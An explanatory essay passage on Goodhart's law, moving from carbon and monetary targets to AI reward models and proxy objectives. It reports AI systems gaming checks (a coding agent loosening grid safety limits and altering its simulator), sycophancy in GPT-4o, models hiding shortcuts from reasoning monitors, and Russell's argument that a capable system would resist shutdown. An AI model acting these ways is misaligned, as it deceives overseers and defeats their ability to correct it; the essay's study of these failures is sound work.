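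According to a footnote in the National Bureau of Statistics of China's *Statistical Communiqué of the People's Republic of China* for 2025, carbon intensity covers emissions from "energy activities and industrial production". In the previous year's footnote, the bureau mentioned only the prices it used to measure output. Elsewhere in the 2025 notes, the bureau repeatedly warns that it has changed a series and calculated growth "on a comparable basis", but it attached no such warning to carbon intensity.

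Myllyvirta (2026), in *China's new carbon metric leaves Germany-sized gap in its emissions*, tried to reconstruct the change. The old measure covered fossil fuels burned for energy or used as raw materials, such as for plastics. The new one seems to add emissions from industrial processes such as cement-making and drop fuels used as raw materials. Both changes improved the result, because cement output had fallen by 30 per cent since 2020 in a property slump, while the use of fuels as raw materials had grown by about 13 per cent a year.

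Anyone can turn the two versions into emissions:

emissions in 2025 / emissions in 2020 = (1 − cut in intensity) × growth factor of output

Output grew by about 30 per cent, so a 12.4 per cent cut in carbon intensity means that emissions rose by 14 per cent (0.876 × 1.30 = 1.14), while a 17.7 per cent cut means that they rose by only 7 per cent. Myllyvirta then estimated how much of the difference the new scope could explain.

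| Way of counting | Rise in annual emissions, 2020 to 2025 (million tonnes) |
|---|---|
| Old scope | 1,430 |
| New scope, rebuilt from data on fuels and products | 1,070 |
| New scope, implied by the official 17.7 per cent | 690 |

The new scope accounts for about half of the difference and leaves 380 million tonnes a year unexplained. Either the new rules omit something else or officials aren't recording all the emissions, perhaps in the chemical industry. Official figures for that industry's process emissions rose by 13 per cent between 2018 and 2021, while its use of fuels as raw materials rose by 29 per cent.

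In Dialogue Earth's *China's new carbon-intensity measure has not changed its climate pledges*, three energy specialists defend the change. The binding target now also covers emissions from industrial processes such as making cement and steel. China's international pledge for 2030 depends on a separate national inventory that a domestic statistic can't alter. The specialists also warn that estimating emissions from intensity is uncertain, partly because statisticians keep revising the figures for economic output. They accept that the timing makes the result look better, but they think it makes sense to add these emissions while cement output is shrinking, since any later rebound will then count against the target.

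That is a reasonable case for using the wider measure from 2026 onwards. It doesn't justify comparing 17.7 per cent with the 18 per cent target, which the government had set for a different measure. The defenders estimate a fall of 13 to 15 per cent under the old scope, which is also a clear miss. The government could have published both results, which would have let it improve the measure and admit the miss.

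China now aims to cut carbon intensity by a further 17 per cent by 2030, according to Xinhua's *China targets 17-pct cut in carbon intensity by 2030* (2026). Myllyvirta thinks the new definition makes both this target and the international pledge easier to meet. China's next report to the United Nations, due by the end of 2026, should help to show whether the change has really left the pledge unaffected.

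### Replacing the measure

A government can also drop one measure and adopt another. China has done both with its air standards. In 2000, after growing traffic had caused cities to miss the standards, the regulator removed nitrogen oxides from the pollutants it counted. In 2012 it added PM2.5, the fine particles that do much of the damage to health. Officials could describe either change as an update, but only the second made the index a more accurate measure of the air people were breathing.

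China's new five-year plan also drops the binding target for energy intensity and gives more prominence to carbon intensity, according to Carbon Brief's *What does China’s 15th ‘five-year plan’ mean for climate change?* This corrects a fault behind the power cuts of 2010. Under the old target, a province had as much reason to switch off a factory running on wind power as one running on coal.

Britain began setting monetary targets in 1976 and went through a longer series of replacements. The government wanted low inflation and used the growth of the money supply as a proxy. Its preferred measure was sterling M3, which consisted of cash and sterling bank deposits. To hold it down, the Bank of England penalised banks whose interest-bearing deposits grew too fast, a scheme known as the corset. Banks responded by guaranteeing their customers' short-term debts, which investors could then buy instead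 of making deposits. The lending continued, but sterling M3 no longer included it.

In March 1980 Margaret Thatcher's government announced a target of 7 to 11 per cent growth in sterling M3 for the coming year, with slower growth after that. The Bank ended the corset in June, and much of the hidden lending reappeared in the figures. Sterling M3 grew by about 5 per cent in July alone and by nearly 20 per cent over the target period. Part of this increase, like the jump in Chinese dust readings, corrected numbers that had been too low.

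Other evidence suggested that policy was already tight. Interest rates had reached 17 per cent, the pound was strong and manufacturing was shrinking. Inflation fell from 18 per cent in 1980 to under 5 per cent in 1983, even though the government had badly missed its target for sterling M3. Ministers therefore had good reason to stop relying on that measure, but they also made their targets easier. In 1982 they raised the planned range for the coming year from 5–9 per cent to 8–12 per cent and applied it to three measures of money instead of one. Sterling M3 then grew by about 11 per cent, which was within the new range but above the old one.

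In 1984 the government added a target for M0, which was almost entirely notes and coins, and by 1987 it had dropped its target for sterling M3. M0 was more predictable, partly because it mostly followed what people were already spending. It gave much less warning of the credit boom of the late 1980s than broad money did, and inflation was above 9 per cent again by 1990. In 1992, after a spell of targeting the exchange rate, the government adopted a target for inflation itself.

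There was an argument for each replacement, but a government that changes its measure whenever it misses a target is hard to hold to any commitment. Britain could stop replacing its measures because statisticians can measure inflation every month. Climate policy has no equivalent, so whoever replaces a carbon target will have to choose another proxy.

### Carrying a surplus forward

Britain's Climate Change Act of 2008 limits emissions over five-year periods. If the country emits less than its limit, the government may add the surplus to the next period's limit. For 2018 to 2022 the limit was 2,544 million tonnes, and emissions were 391 million tonnes below it. The Climate Change Committee, the government's independent adviser, opposed a 2024 proposal to carry that surplus forward.

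The limit for 2023 to 2027 was 1,950 million tonnes, or 390 million a year. Adding the whole surplus would have raised it by a fifth, to 468 million a year. Emissions in the previous period averaged about 431 million a year, so the country could have increased its emissions and still met the limit.

Carrying a surplus forward can be reasonable, because early cuts do some good and a country that got no credit for them would have a reason to delay. But the Committee attributed most of this surplus to events such as the pandemic and slow economic growth, not to climate policy. Parliament had also approved both limits when the aim for 2050 was a cut of 80 per cent, before it adopted net zero in 2019. So the surplus was partly due to a loose earlier limit. Australia built up a similar surplus under the Kyoto Protocol, helped by the generous baseline it had negotiated. It planned to count that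 surplus towards its 2030 target but dropped the idea in 2020.

Manheim points out that a fixed target gives people no reason to continue once they have met it. Letting them carry surplus savings forward gives them a reason, but it rewards luck as much as effort. A fairer rule would carry forward only the savings that an independent body could trace to policy, though these would be difficult to calculate. It would also carry misses forward, as Irish law does by deducting excess emissions from the next carbon budget. Britain's monetary targets, by contrast, started again each year from whatever level the money supply had reached.

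### A review every two years

Manheim recommends deciding in advance when to review any measure and what should trigger an earlier review, because behaviour changes and a good measure can gradually go wrong. The EU's 2040 law schedules such a review every two years. The Commission must assess progress, taking account of science, technology, energy prices and the competitiveness of European industry, and may propose changes to the target.

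New research on how much carbon forests store is a reason to correct the accounts, since it bears on whether the number still measures what it should. High energy prices are a reason to want a slower transition, but they don't make the count of emissions less accurate. Because the law puts both kinds of issue in one review, a government can present a change in ambition as a technical adjustment.

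The review can weaken the target even if nobody changes it. A steelmaker, for example, might build a cleaner furnace only if it expects a carbon price of at least €150 a tonne. If it expects €160 if the target stands and €80 if governments relax it, a 20 per cent chance of relaxation lowers the expected price to €144, and the steelmaker waits. When many firms wait, emissions stay high, and at the next review ministers can argue that the target has become unrealistic.

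The target stays in place unless the Commission proposes a change and both the European Parliament and enough governments accept it. Opponents reopened the bargain over the carbon market in the month the law passed, without needing a scheduled review. A review could help supporters, since it obliges the Commission to publish evidence of a shortfall while there is still time to act. The review probably protects the accuracy of the accounts better than it protects the level of the target. Governments could improve it by asking independent scientists to check the counting rules and holding a separate vote on the level of the target. In Britain, ministers can change a carbon budget only if circumstances have changed significantly since Parliament approved it, and only after taking the Committee's advice.

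### Making a target harder to game

Preventing gaming takes less effort than detecting it. Manheim suggests that designers imagine how they would cheat a target before it takes effect. This requires people who know the industry and are free to criticize the plan, and someone must act on what they find. Scientists had published warnings about indirect forest clearing by 2008, but Europe still adopted its biofuel target in 2009. If designers respond to every loophole with another rule, they may also end up dictating methods. A school that counts classroom hours discourages teachers from preparing lessons, but if it then lists every useful activity, teachers can no longer choose the ones their pupils need.

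Using several measures is a natural response to a number that omits too much. If a school's score covers only reading and arithmetic, adding even a crude measure of art would give the school some reason to keep teaching it. But the measures must fail in different ways, because testing more subjects is no protection if pupils cheat in all the tests. A government with several measures can also point to whichever looks best, which became easier in Britain after 1982. Neth observes that even a set of proxies can miss something that nobody knows how to measure.

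Randomisation discourages gaming. A ministry could publish ten indicators and draw lots at the end of the year to choose the three that determine rewards. Nobody would know in advance which ones to manipulate, but an official who had done well on the other seven would feel cheated, and the reward would no longer reflect how much each indicator matters. People accept random inspections more readily. If a company saves €10,000 by understating its emissions and inspectors check one company in twenty, a fine of more than €200,000 means that cheating loses money on average. That works only if the inspectors can recognise a false report and the courts will enforce the fine.

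Evaluators can also choose the measure after people have acted, so that they can look at the results and discard any indicator that someone has obviously manipulated. But a government also chooses its measure afterwards when it changes a definition to turn a miss into a near success. As safeguards, Manheim proposes restricting the choice to a list published beforehand and giving the decision to a third party with no stake in it. Even then, the incentive is weaker because people learn late what they were supposed to have done.

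### Secrecy and consent

Secrecy works well in examinations, where pupils know the syllabus but not the questions. According to Manheim, it requires a goal that people understand without seeing the measure, and a measure they can't easily guess. Once officials have handed out rewards a few times, everyone can work out what earned them, so a secret measure is best used once and then replaced. Secrecy also gives people a reason to bribe the few who know the measure, and those few may have their own reasons to want good results.

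A secret measure is poorly suited to a target that parties have negotiated. The farmers' party in the invented coalition agreed to a cut in emissions because it could see which emissions counted. If the measure were secret, the party couldn't know what it had conceded, and voters couldn't check whether the government had kept its promise. A company could also fairly object to being fined under a secret rule.

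Governments can keep some details of inspections secret without losing public consent. A parliament can vote openly on what counts as a tonne, the penalties and the number of inspections, while inspectors keep the dates and places secret until afterwards. The public has then agreed to the rule, and the secrecy only stops those being inspected from preparing for a visit.

### Changing the proxy or stopping

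Neth considers two remedies that apply once optimisation is under way. One is to keep changing the proxy, which Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved can stop the omitted attributes from falling to their floors. At each step, the optimiser compares how much true value it would gain from putting another unit of resources into each attribute. It then shifts resources only between the attributes with the highest and lowest gains, holding the others constant.

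If another million euros would produce 5 units of value in home insulation, 3 in forests and 1 in roads, the government moves money from roads to insulation and keeps forest spending the same. As it insulates more homes, each extra million spent on insulation produces less value, so it measures again and may find that forests now offer the largest gain. Under the model's assumptions, this process leads to the best possible state. Neth objects that the government would have to measure every attribute and know how much each one matters, and that if it could do so, it wouldn't need a proxy.

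The other remedy is to pursue the proxy until things get worse and then stop. This requires knowing only whether things are getting better or worse. In the two-attribute example that starts at (3, 3), a government that stopped as soon as the total began to fall would end with a total of 6.58, very close to the best possible, instead of 4.25.

The benefit depends on how soon the government notices. If it notices when x has reached 4, the total has already fallen back to 6, and at 4.2 it is down to 4.9. This is a serious weakness for climate policy, which produces its effects over decades. Neth adds that things may get worse for other reasons. A recession in the year after a carbon target takes effect might be unrelated, but the target's opponents will blame the target. The law may also prevent a government from simply stopping, and a target that ministers can suspend whenever they think things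 are getting worse won't persuade many companies to invest.

### Telling a correction from a dilution

Neth argues that moving the goalposts is often reasonable. When a machine passes a test of intelligence and sceptics ask for a harder one, they may have learned what the first test missed. Those sceptics are making the test harder, though. Governments that revise their own targets usually make them easier, so they should have more to explain. The following questions help to separate a correction from a dilution:

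- Did officials announce the change before they knew the result? China's new carbon-intensity figure came after years of reports that pointed to a miss.
- Have they published the old and new figures for the same years? If not, outsiders will have to reconstruct them, as Myllyvirta did.
- Did they adjust the target and the baseline along with the measure? A target of 18 per cent under one definition may be equivalent to 20 per cent under another.
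- Does the new number agree better with a measurement that nobody is rewarded for? The automated dust readings passed this test.
- Does the same reasoning apply when it makes the target harder? The Kyoto rule on land clearing raised some countries' baselines and lowered nobody's.
- How many tonnes must the country still cut in practice? If the answer has fallen, legislators should vote on the change as a weaker target, even if the new measure is more accurate.

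## Giving a proxy objective to an AI system

People can correct a bad target only if whoever is pursuing it lets them. The computer scientist Stuart Russell (2019), writing in the New York Times, imagined a case where they can't. Someone asks a highly capable climate control system to restore atmospheric carbon dioxide to its preindustrial level, and the system concludes that the solution is to reduce the human population to zero. Wells, in *Could asking A.I. the wrong question lead to humanity’s downfall?*, reports a variant that Russell gave on BBC Radio 4, in which the designers forbid killing but the system could still persuade people to have fewer children until nobody was left.

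An AI system told to reduce the amount of carbon dioxide in the air could do harm without cheating. That amount is a physical quantity that no accounting rule can alter, so in that respect it is a better proxy than the national totals that governments negotiate. But it leaves out everything else people value, and a strong enough optimiser will sacrifice what is left out, as in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model.

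### What a coalition has that the machine lacks

In a coalition, some parties defend things that the target omits. The EU's 2040 target covers only emissions, but the law around it also mentions energy prices and defence because some governments insisted on them. In Russell's example, nobody represents any concern other than carbon dioxide.

A coalition is also slow, because negotiations take years and companies need more years to rebuild a steelworks or design a car. The delay adds to warming but gives people time to notice side effects while they are still small. A coalition can also stop pursuing its target, because a government can hold up a vote, ministers can suspend a rule and voters can replace the ministers.

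Russell rejects the claim, made by some AI researchers, that people could always switch a dangerous machine off. He compares it to saying that we can always play better moves than a superhuman chess program. A system that can plan the recovery of the atmosphere can also foresee that people may interfere, and prevent them. It has a reason to do this even without a survival instinct, because it can't finish the job once someone has switched it off.

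Russell's remedy is to build machines that are uncertain about what people want. *If We Succeed* (Russell, 2022) describes results showing that such a machine has a reason to let people switch it off, or at least no reason to resist. Suppose a plan has a 60 per cent chance of being worth 10 to people and a 40 per cent chance of being worth −20. Carrying it out at once is worth −2 on average, and doing nothing is worth 0. If the machine first shows people the plan and lets them reject it if they dislike it, the average rises to 6. A machine that was certain the plan was worth 10 would gain nothing by showing it to people first.

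The calculation assumes that people can tell a good plan from a bad one, and it treats them as a single person. Russell considers it an open problem how a machine should decide when its actions affect people with different preferences, which is the problem coalitions exist to handle.

### Where the comparison fails

Nobody would have proposed or carried out a European policy that would kill all Europeans, because every negotiator, official and engineer would have been among the victims. Governments therefore did not have to bargain for a clause forbidding it. People are safe from that outcome because other people do the work, and the bargaining adds little protection. A coalition can be nearly as careless as an AI system about things that matter only to outsiders. Many parties negotiated Europe's biofuel target at length, but people in distant forests had no vote.

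Human institutions can also pursue one number for a long time without anyone stopping them. In an interview published by the NZ Herald, Russell called the fossil fuel industry a machine with human components and the fixed objective of maximising profit, and said that it had outwitted the rest of humanity. The comparison is a little unfair to the people who work in the industry, who can resign, leak documents or vote for a carbon tax. But it shows that a system can escape control even when it acts slowly and is staffed by humans.

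Current AI systems are in some ways easier to stop than a law. A company can withdraw a faulty model within days, while the EU is taking until 2030 to stop counting palm oil toward a target it set in 2009. Russell warns about machines capable enough to prevent people from withdrawing them.

The example also describes an unusually literal machine. A current language model has learnt from an enormous amount of human writing, and when asked how to restore carbon dioxide to its old level, it will discuss solar power and forests. Its developers still use proxies, but earlier, when they train the model to give answers that score well.

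### Reward models and overoptimisation

A developer can't ask a person to judge each of the millions of answers a language model produces in training, so the developer shows people pairs of answers, records which they prefer and trains a second model, called a reward model, to predict their choices. The reward model gives each answer a score, and the developer optimises the language model for that score. The simplest method is best-of-n sampling, in which the language model writes n answers and the developer keeps the highest-scoring one. In reinforcement learning, the developer adjusts the language model itself so that high-scoring answers become more likely.

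Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured what happens when developers push the score too far. Human judgements are expensive, so a large "gold" reward model stood in for people. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and the researchers used 90,000 of them to train smaller reward models as proxies for it. They could then optimise for a proxy's score and check the gold score as often as they liked. For best-of-n sampling, the gold score followed the formula

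true reward = d(α − βd)

Here d measures how far the chosen answers have moved from what the language model would have written without selection. It is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. For best-of-n sampling, this divergence equals log n − (n − 1)/n. The coefficients α and β depend on the reward model. At first the αd term dominates and the answers improve. As d grows, the βd² term cancels more of that gain, so the true reward peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting value at d = α/β.

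The table uses invented coefficients, α = 1 and β = 0.2, which put the peak at d = 2.5.

| Answers to choose from | d | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.18 | 0.90 |
| 100 | 1.90 | 1.18 |
| 1,400 | 2.50 | 1.25 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 1.16 |
| 1,000,000 | 3.58 | 1.02 |

Most of the benefit comes from the first ten answers. Choosing from a million answers gives a worse result than choosing from a hundred, even though the winning answer has a higher proxy score. Best-of-n optimizes the proxy only weakly, so with these coefficients it would take about 200 billion answers to lose the whole gain.

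Gao and colleagues fitted their formula to experiments with up to 1,000 answers, and it also held when they tested it with up to 60,000. For reinforcement learning they found a different curve, d(α − β log d), which also rises and then falls. Larger reward models and more training data delayed the decline. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than guessing. A common safeguard is to penalise the language model for moving too far from its starting point. In their tests this worked no better than stopping early, though they warn that this may depend on their settings.

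They explain the decline mainly as extremal Goodhart. Longer answers may nearly always be better in the training data, so the reward model learns to favour length. Heavy optimisation then produces answers far longer than anyone wants. Fresh human judgements help because they cover these longer answers. If the coefficients stay constant, splitting the training into k rounds, each with a new reward model, raises the final score by βd log k.

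These experiments used models from the GPT-3 family, which are several generations old, so the curves are now mainly of historical interest. The gold model was itself a stand-in for what people want, and the experiments did not measure the gap between its scores and those wants. Gao and colleagues thought their models were too weak to manipulate the proxy deliberately, and warned that the curves might no longer hold once models could.

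### When the errors have heavy tails

Overoptimisation does not always make things worse. The ministry that chose among overestimated projects still did better than it would have by choosing at random, but that result depended on the errors following a bell curve, where very large errors are extremely rare. Under a heavy-tailed distribution, such as a power law, very large errors are uncommon but still frequent enough to matter, as are very large fortunes and earthquakes.

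*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) shows that the effect of selecting on a proxy measure depends on how the goal and the measure's error are distributed. The paper writes the measure as M = G + ξ, where G is the goal and ξ is an error independent of it. If both follow bell curves, selecting for a higher M always raises the expected G, although the correlation between M and G among the top candidates slowly fades. If G has an upper limit and ξ follows a power law, selection raises the expected G at first, then lowers it. At the extreme, the selected candidates are no better than average.

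The reason is that a mediocre candidate with a huge error can outscore an excellent candidate with a small one. Suppose G lies between 0 and 1, the probability density of an error of size x falls in proportion to x^−3.5, and we look only at candidates who score above 3. Everyone in this group needed a large error to get in. For a candidate whose true value is g, the average score is

3 + (3 − g)/1.5

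Worthless candidates in the group therefore score 5 on average and perfect ones about 4.3, so a higher score within the group is evidence of a worse candidate.

A high overall correlation between a proxy and the goal gives little protection against the harm of selecting too hard on the proxy. El-Mhamdi and Hoang suggest that with heavy-tailed errors and a correlation of 0.9, selecting less than about half of the candidates can be counter-productive. Selecting the top 1 per cent safely would require a correlation of about 0.99995. This rule of thumb can be too pessimistic. When the goal also follows a power law, the harm may begin only at much stricter selection, and when the goal's tail is heavier than the errors', the proxy remains excellent however strict the selection.

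They also simulated a content recommender that gradually changes what its user likes. The test used to choose the system assumed that users' tastes were more stable than they were. Across 100,000 versions of the system, the test score and the true score had a correlation of 0.8. Yet the version with the best test score had a true score of 986, while the highest true score was 56,539. The simulation is deliberately simple, and El-Mhamdi and Hoang call it suggestive rather than compelling, but it shows how a modest mistake in the test can lead to very large errors when a system changes its users.

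Errors often depend on the goal, for instance when the worst projects have the most to hide. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, allowed for this. With bell curves, the dependence changes little, and the goal keeps rising provided it varies more than the error does. They then built a heavy-tailed case in which low values of the goal tend to come with large errors. Selecting for the measure drove the goal towards zero, its minimum, in proportion to

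1 / m^(b − 1)

where m is the score needed for selection and a larger b means a lighter tail. If m rises tenfold, the goal falls to a hundredth of its previous value when b is 3, and to a thousandth when b is 4. So the lighter tail did more damage here, and knowing how heavy the tail is may not be enough to judge whether a proxy is safe. Somebody would also have to know which candidates have the large errors.

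### How much a designer would have to specify

A designer who discovers a harmful loophole can usually close it. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) examines how much a designer would have to specify in advance to make an objective safe for an extremely capable agent. The paper considers objectives that depend only on outcomes, not on the actions that lead to them.

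In one of their examples, a company uses a coding agent to maintain the software for an electricity grid, and rewards it for keeping outages low and passing regular simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, which the software triggers when a sensor reading crosses a safety limit. The agent loosens the limits, which reduces outages, and alters the simulator so the code still passes. This puts the grid at risk of a catastrophic blackout. An agent that acted at random would be unlikely to do any of this, since it would struggle even to get a change to the code accepted.

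Marklund and colleagues define a catastrophe by comparing two averages. One is the value of letting an agent act with no knowledge of the world or of what people want, which is useless but mostly harmless. The other is the value that results when a capable agent optimises an objective chosen without regard to what people want, which they assume is much lower. They call performance catastrophic if it falls below a safety threshold between the two. Their main theorem is that a designer who wants to stay above the threshold must convey at least

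D / p

bits of information about what people want. D measures how far the threshold lies above the value of optimising an unrelated objective, with an allowance for how much that value varies. The other quantity, p, is the highest chance that a capable agent could bring about any one specific outcome if it tried, averaged over the worlds it might find itself in. If p is tiny, the designer can't simply name one good outcome, because it will probably be unattainable, and has to supply a long list of alternatives.

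Suppose the best possible outcome is worth 1, the threshold is 0.5 and an unrelated objective yields 0.01 including the allowance, so that D is about 2.3 bits. If p is one in a million, the designer needs at least 2.3 million bits, or about 290 kilobytes, which is less than a typical photo file. If p is one in a billion billion, the minimum is about 290 million gigabytes. Marklund and colleagues expect real problems to be closer to the second case, with millions or billions of outcomes that might each take terabytes to describe. Nobody has measured either quantity for a real system.

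The theorem also assumes that the agent can't learn anything about the value of one outcome from the value of another. People and current AI systems don't learn that way. Someone who knows that a blackout in Paris is bad can guess that one in Lyon would be too. A second theorem assumes that the agent generalises perfectly within groups of similar outcomes but not between them, and Marklund and colleagues argue that the bound could still be enormous. They leave more realistic kinds of generalisation to future work.

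Marklund and colleagues also assume that the designer sets the objective once, before the agent learns about the world. Real developers collect new feedback and change their objectives, which the paper describes as a promising way to avoid the problem. Most deployed models have stopped training, so they aren't explicitly maximising a reward when people use them. The paper's claim that its results apply to any objective the AI industry now produces is therefore broader than its conclusion, which leaves open whether such models are safe.

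Another of their theorems, Goldilocks' Law, is more encouraging. If some of the best uninformed ways of acting can turn out better than others, an objective can convey very little about what people want and still lead to improvement, provided the designer limits the agent's optimisation enough. Such a limit resembles stopping at 1,400 answers in the best-of-n example. The theorem guarantees that the limit exists but doesn't give its value or the size of the improvement.

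### Counting everything and weighting it wrongly

Developers who check before release that a model's values closely match people's can still miss an error that causes these problems. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which an AI system controls two railway switches, which have four possible settings between them. People value three of the settings at 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and the fourth, which makes two trains crash, at 0. A system that agrees about the first three but values the crash at 1 will choose the crash, even though it is right about three-quarters of the settings. With 20 switches there are about a million settings, and one error among them could be enough to make the system choose a crash.

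For worlds that vary continuously, they prove that a catastrophic proxy can pass any test of this kind, however strict, as long as the test tolerates some disagreement. They construct such a proxy by adding a very thin spike to people's true values at the worst possible state. Random checks almost never land on the spike, but an optimiser with unlimited power ends up there.

The third model bears most directly on political compromise. Its proxy includes everything people care about and increases with each good thing, but it may trade one off against another at the wrong rate. The worst possible outcome is the lowest-valued point on the frontier, the set of states where increasing one good thing means reducing another.

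Neth's two-attribute world shows how wrong the weights have to be. Its true value is x + y, subject to 2^x + 2^y ≤ 20. Suppose the optimiser maximises wx + y instead.

| Weight on x | x | y | True value, x + y |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.32 | 3.32 | 6.64 |
| 3 | 3.91 | 2.32 | 6.23 |
| 9 | 4.17 | 1 | 5.17 |
| 19 or more | 4.25 | 0 | 4.25 |

Getting the weight wrong by a factor of three loses about 6 per cent of the possible value. If the weight is wrong by a factor of nineteen, y disappears completely, as if it had been left out of the objective. A farmers' party that gets farm incomes into an objective has therefore won little until it knows their weight, while a firm minimum would protect those incomes at any weight.

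These results show that a dangerous proxy can exist, but not that training is likely to produce one. Cross and colleagues acknowledge this, describing their spike as not particularly natural. Training tends to favour simpler patterns, which should make isolated spikes less likely, but wrong weights are an ordinary mistake. Like Marklund and colleagues, Cross and colleagues favour limiting optimisation. One option is a quantiliser, which picks at random from, say, the best tenth of its possible actions instead of always taking the best.

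### Pooling people's ratings

Many of the weights in an AI system's objective come from disagreements among the people who rate its answers. A reward model usually gives an answer the same score regardless of who asked the question or who rated the answer. When raters want different things, the score is a compromise between their preferences, which they did not negotiate.

Anand Siththaranjan, Cassidy Laidlaw and Dylan Hadfield-Menell showed in *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) that standard training on such comparisons can act like a Borda count, a voting system in which candidates get more points the higher each voter ranks them. The equivalent for an answer is how often it wins when raters compare it with the alternatives.

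Suppose 100 people rank three answers to a medical question. Sixty prefer the frank answer, then the cautious one, then the evasive one. The other 40 prefer the cautious answer, then the evasive one, then the frank one.

| Answer | Wins against the other two | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Frank | 60% and 60% | 60% |
| Cautious | 40% and 100% | 70% |
| Evasive | 40% and 0% | 20% |

The cautious answer gets the highest score, although 60 of the 100 raters prefer the frank one. If the developer had left out the evasive answer, the frank answer would have won by 60 to 40. A developer can therefore change the winner unintentionally, and without anyone noticing, by adding an answer that nobody ranks first.

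The cautious answer may well be a good compromise, but the comparisons don't record how strongly people feel. The 40 would give the same rankings whether they found the frank answer slightly rude or it led some of them to stop taking a medicine they need. Raters can also influence the result by misreporting their preferences. If the 60 pretend to like the cautious answer least, its average falls to 40 per cent and the frank answer wins. In a parliament, other parties would at least know how the 60 had voted.

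Siththaranjan and colleagues propose that a reward model estimate a range of scores for each answer instead of a single score. A wide range indicates that people disagree, and the developer can then avoid answers that some people would find very bad. In experiments on data that mixed helpfulness and harmlessness ratings, this made chatbots less vulnerable to prompts designed to bypass their safeguards. The developer still has to decide how much weight to give a minority's objection.

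### Mixing reward signals

Developers also combine several reward signals, much as a coalition adds one party's demand to another's. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, and users found that the new version flattered them and endorsed bad ideas. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days after completing its release.

In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI explained that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People sometimes prefer an agreeable answer to a correct one. Each of OpenAI's changes had looked useful separately, but the company believed that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had kept flattery in check.

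A small weight can be enough to do this. Suppose a candid answer scores 8 on the main signal and 4 on user approval, while a flattering answer scores 6 and 9. With reward = main signal + w × approval, the candid answer earns the higher reward when w is below 0.4. Above 0.4, training favours flattery, even though the main signal hasn't changed. At w = 0.41, for example, the main signal still has more than twice the weight of approval.

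OpenAI's tests before the release had mostly looked good, and users in a small trial seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers had felt that it was slightly off, but the company had no specific test for flattery and released it. The user trial was a poor check on the new reward because both depended on what users liked in the moment. The experts' opinions were more independent of that reward, and OpenAI later said it should have paid more attention to them.

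### Penalising what a model writes about its shortcuts

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, so developers can check it for misbehaviour that the final answer doesn't reveal. The value of this reasoning depends on nobody having a reason to distort it, and the same condition applied to the satellite measurements of Chinese dust.

*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, published by Google on 13 October 2026, describes a training run that broke this condition. The company had a penalty for taking shortcuts and mistakenly applied it to a model's written reasoning. By Google's figures, shortcuts that the model discussed openly fell by 61 per cent, but the share of shortcuts that it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 per cent to 36.4 per cent. Anyone who counted only the openly discussed shortcuts would have thought the training a success.

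The English ambulance services that "corrected" their response times had also learnt to avoid a penalty by changing the record. The model need not have intended to hide anything, since training made reasoning that mentioned shortcuts less common. One accidental run can't show how often this would happen elsewhere, but a deliberate experiment at OpenAI had already produced a similar result. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, Baker, Huizinga and colleagues (2025) penalised a model for reasoning that revealed plans to cheat on coding tasks. With enough of this training, the model hid its plans and still cheated at a significant rate. Google cites its accidental run as an example of why it doesn't penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

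A drawback of the rule is that developers can't use the reasoning to train bad behaviour away directly. Google DeepMind's *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)* (2026) mentions a framework for analysing when developers can safely optimise a model's reasoning. It also cautions that people may not be able to understand what a model writes, even when the model has to write down the information it needs.

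### What becomes easy to pursue

Paul Christiano, who helped develop training from human feedback, argued in *What failure looks like* (2019) that AI could do great harm even without a single machine like Russell's. Trial and error works well when the results are quick to measure. A political campaign can test a hundred messages and keep whichever wins the most votes, but it can't as easily test a hundred ways of helping voters understand an issue. People currently pursue goals that are harder to measure by thinking and arguing about what they want. Machine learning makes trial and error much more powerful, and Christiano feared it would do less for goals that nobody can score.

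Society would then get better at reducing reported crime than at preventing crime, and better at making customers spend than at giving them what they need. For a while people would notice the failures and improve the measures. But as the economy grew more complicated, they would need AI systems to find the failures and improve the measures too, and those systems would also learn from something measurable. People might never all agree that things had gone wrong.

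Hospitals and schools already behave partly like this without any AI, which makes the argument more plausible. But the argument can also be too pessimistic, since the four-hour target saved lives even though hospitals gamed it. Pursuing a measurable target harder does damage only once the target has diverged far enough from the goal.

The best reply to Christiano is that AI also changes what people can measure. Governments often choose crude proxies because better ones cost too much. An inspectorate can't afford to have doctors reread every emergency patient's notes, so it measures how long each patient stays. A language model could read all the notes and estimate whether each patient received the right treatment. People can also describe a goal to the model in ordinary words, including parts they couldn't turn into a formula. Christiano's own research included ways for AI systems to help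 people judge work they couldn't assess alone.

How well this works depends on who checks the model. The model would learn what good care looks like from people's ratings, so it would be another reward model, and hospitals under pressure could learn to write notes that score well. The inspectorate could guard against this by having doctors examine a random sample of patients and keeping their findings out of the hospitals' rewards. If the model's scores rose while the doctors' findings stayed the same, the inspectorate would know that hospitals were improving the notes instead of the care. But it would have to keep paying for the doctors, even in years when the model's scores looked excellent.

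## Agreeing on one number to limit AI

Governments and AI companies also need a proxy when they try to limit how powerful AI systems become. They want people to stay safe and in control, which no instrument can measure. The laws now in force mostly use the amount of computing used to train a model. In November 2026 OpenAI suggested a different number, which measures how well a model predicts text, and its rival Anthropic published objections within two weeks. Bargaining over the measurement rules has barely begun.

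### Counting operations

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations that computers perform to train a model. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training compute exceeds 10^25 operations. The developer must then notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and maintain adequate cybersecurity. An Nvidia A100, a common AI chip of the early 2020s, can perform about 1.9 × 10^20 operations in a week, so 5,000 of them at full speed would take ten and a half weeks to reach the threshold.

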